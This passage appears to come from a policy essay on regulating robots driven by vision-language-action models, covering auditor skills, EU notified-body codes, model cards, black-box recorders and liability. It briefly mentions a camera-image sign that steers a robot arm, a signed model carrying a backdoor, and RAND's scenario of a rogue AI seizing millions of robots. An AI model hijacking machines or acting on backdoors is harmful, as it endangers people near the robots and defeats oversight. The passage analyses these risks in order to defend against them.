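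If a sign in the camera image causes a robot arm to move off course, the security auditor may find no breach, and the safety engineer may find that the arm stayed within its limits. The machine learning researcher can see the model's error but cannot tell whether it matters. A team can combine these skills if one person is responsible for tracing each error from the image to its physical consequence.

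CISA and its partners recommend bringing together experts in OT, IT and AI, and training OT staff in the basics of AI and threat modelling. They warn that staff may misread an AI system's output or be unable to repair it when it malfunctions. Perlo and colleagues similarly call it unrealistic to expect testing laboratories that now check materials and locking mechanisms to also evaluate embodied AI. The size of the skills shortage is unknown because neither group measured how many auditors or laboratories lack the skills.

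The EU's AI Act will require auditors known as notified bodies to state which kinds of AI they can assess, using a list of codes. The list has codes for eleven groups of products and separate codes for technologies, such as image-processing systems and systems built on general-purpose models. A VLA would probably belong to the general-purpose group or to a group for emerging technologies, which includes AI agents.

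But machinery has no product code, because the same law moved it off the list the codes refer to. Notified bodies for machinery must still be competent under the Machinery Regulation, but they do not have to declare which AI technologies they have skills in. A manufacturer looking for an assessor who understands both robot arms and learned policies will have to ask for evidence, such as earlier test reports.

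### Proposals for new duties

Perlo and colleagues want governments to require safety evaluations and certification before embodied AI goes into public use. Each system would come with a model card, a short document that describes its training, test results, intended settings and safety measures. Governments could restrict the system to those settings and audit the companies that make it. The tests would depend on the risk, so a toy would face different requirements from a driverless limousine. A national laboratory or private companies could run the tests.

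Perlo and colleagues also propose "black boxes" that record what a robot sensed, and if possible its reasoning, in the minutes before an accident. For liability, they point to a 2024 British law on automated vehicles that makes a named company responsible for a car while it drives itself. If one company were similarly responsible for the packing robot's decisions, it would have a strong reason to insist on access to the VLA and its records. But Perlo and colleagues caution that such a role was easier to create for cars, which governments already regulated closely, than it would be for care or teaching robots.

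In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American research organisation, worry instead that a hostile state or a rogue AI could take over millions of robots at once. Their proposals include secure connections for human controllers, software updates only at authorised wired charging stations, and limits on speed, range of movement and force. They would also ban the most dangerous combinations of abilities in some settings and set up dedicated institutions, with aviation regulators as a precedent.

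Most of these measures protect against hijacking, which a conventional audit also addresses. Delivering updates by wire instead of wirelessly would not keep out a signed VLA that contains a backdoor. One of their principles does reduce model-level failures: a robot should have only the abilities its job requires, and the manufacturer should justify any others. For example, if a packing arm cannot reach the aisle, no VLA output can make it swing into the aisle. Limiting abilities also narrows the operating conditions, which makes the remaining behaviour easier to test.

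### The case against new duties

Vermeer and colleagues present much of the opposing case themselves. They expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and think existing practices for securing cyber-physical systems could reduce those risks if people applied them properly. They find few, if any, restrictions on robots' abilities without an economic cost. Manufacturers could design products that satisfy the wording of a ban but defeat its purpose, and inspectors might not keep up with the number of robots.

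These are good reasons to be careful with bans. The point about existing practices is weaker for learned policies, because those practices do not measure how learned policies behave.

Another objection is that companies already have reasons to make safe robots. Perlo and colleagues compare this to Apple's use of privacy to sell its products, but answer that competition may instead push companies to release robots too early. In addition, customers can reward safety only if they can see it.

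A stronger objection is about timing. The EU postponed its high-risk duties largely because manufacturers had no standards to follow. Requiring companies to show "appropriate" robustness before anyone has agreed on a test could produce a lot of paperwork and little new information. Small companies would struggle most with the cost. Perlo and colleagues themselves warn that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation overlapped confusingly before the recent change, and that careless new rules could make robots less safe.

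Regulators could avoid part of this problem by requiring suppliers only to publish the number of trials, the conditions, every failure and the model version, without yet setting a pass mark. Suppliers could comply before a standard is finished, and the published results would help committees write one. Compliance would still cost money, and suppliers could choose easy conditions unless the rules required trials that represent the robot's intended work.

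The need for a legal duty also depends on the buyer. A warehouse can write a test into its purchase contract and refuse a robot that fails. A family buying a household robot can't negotiate access to the model or run 300 trials in its kitchen, so it relies on what the law requires of the manufacturer, but household robots are also the hardest to test.
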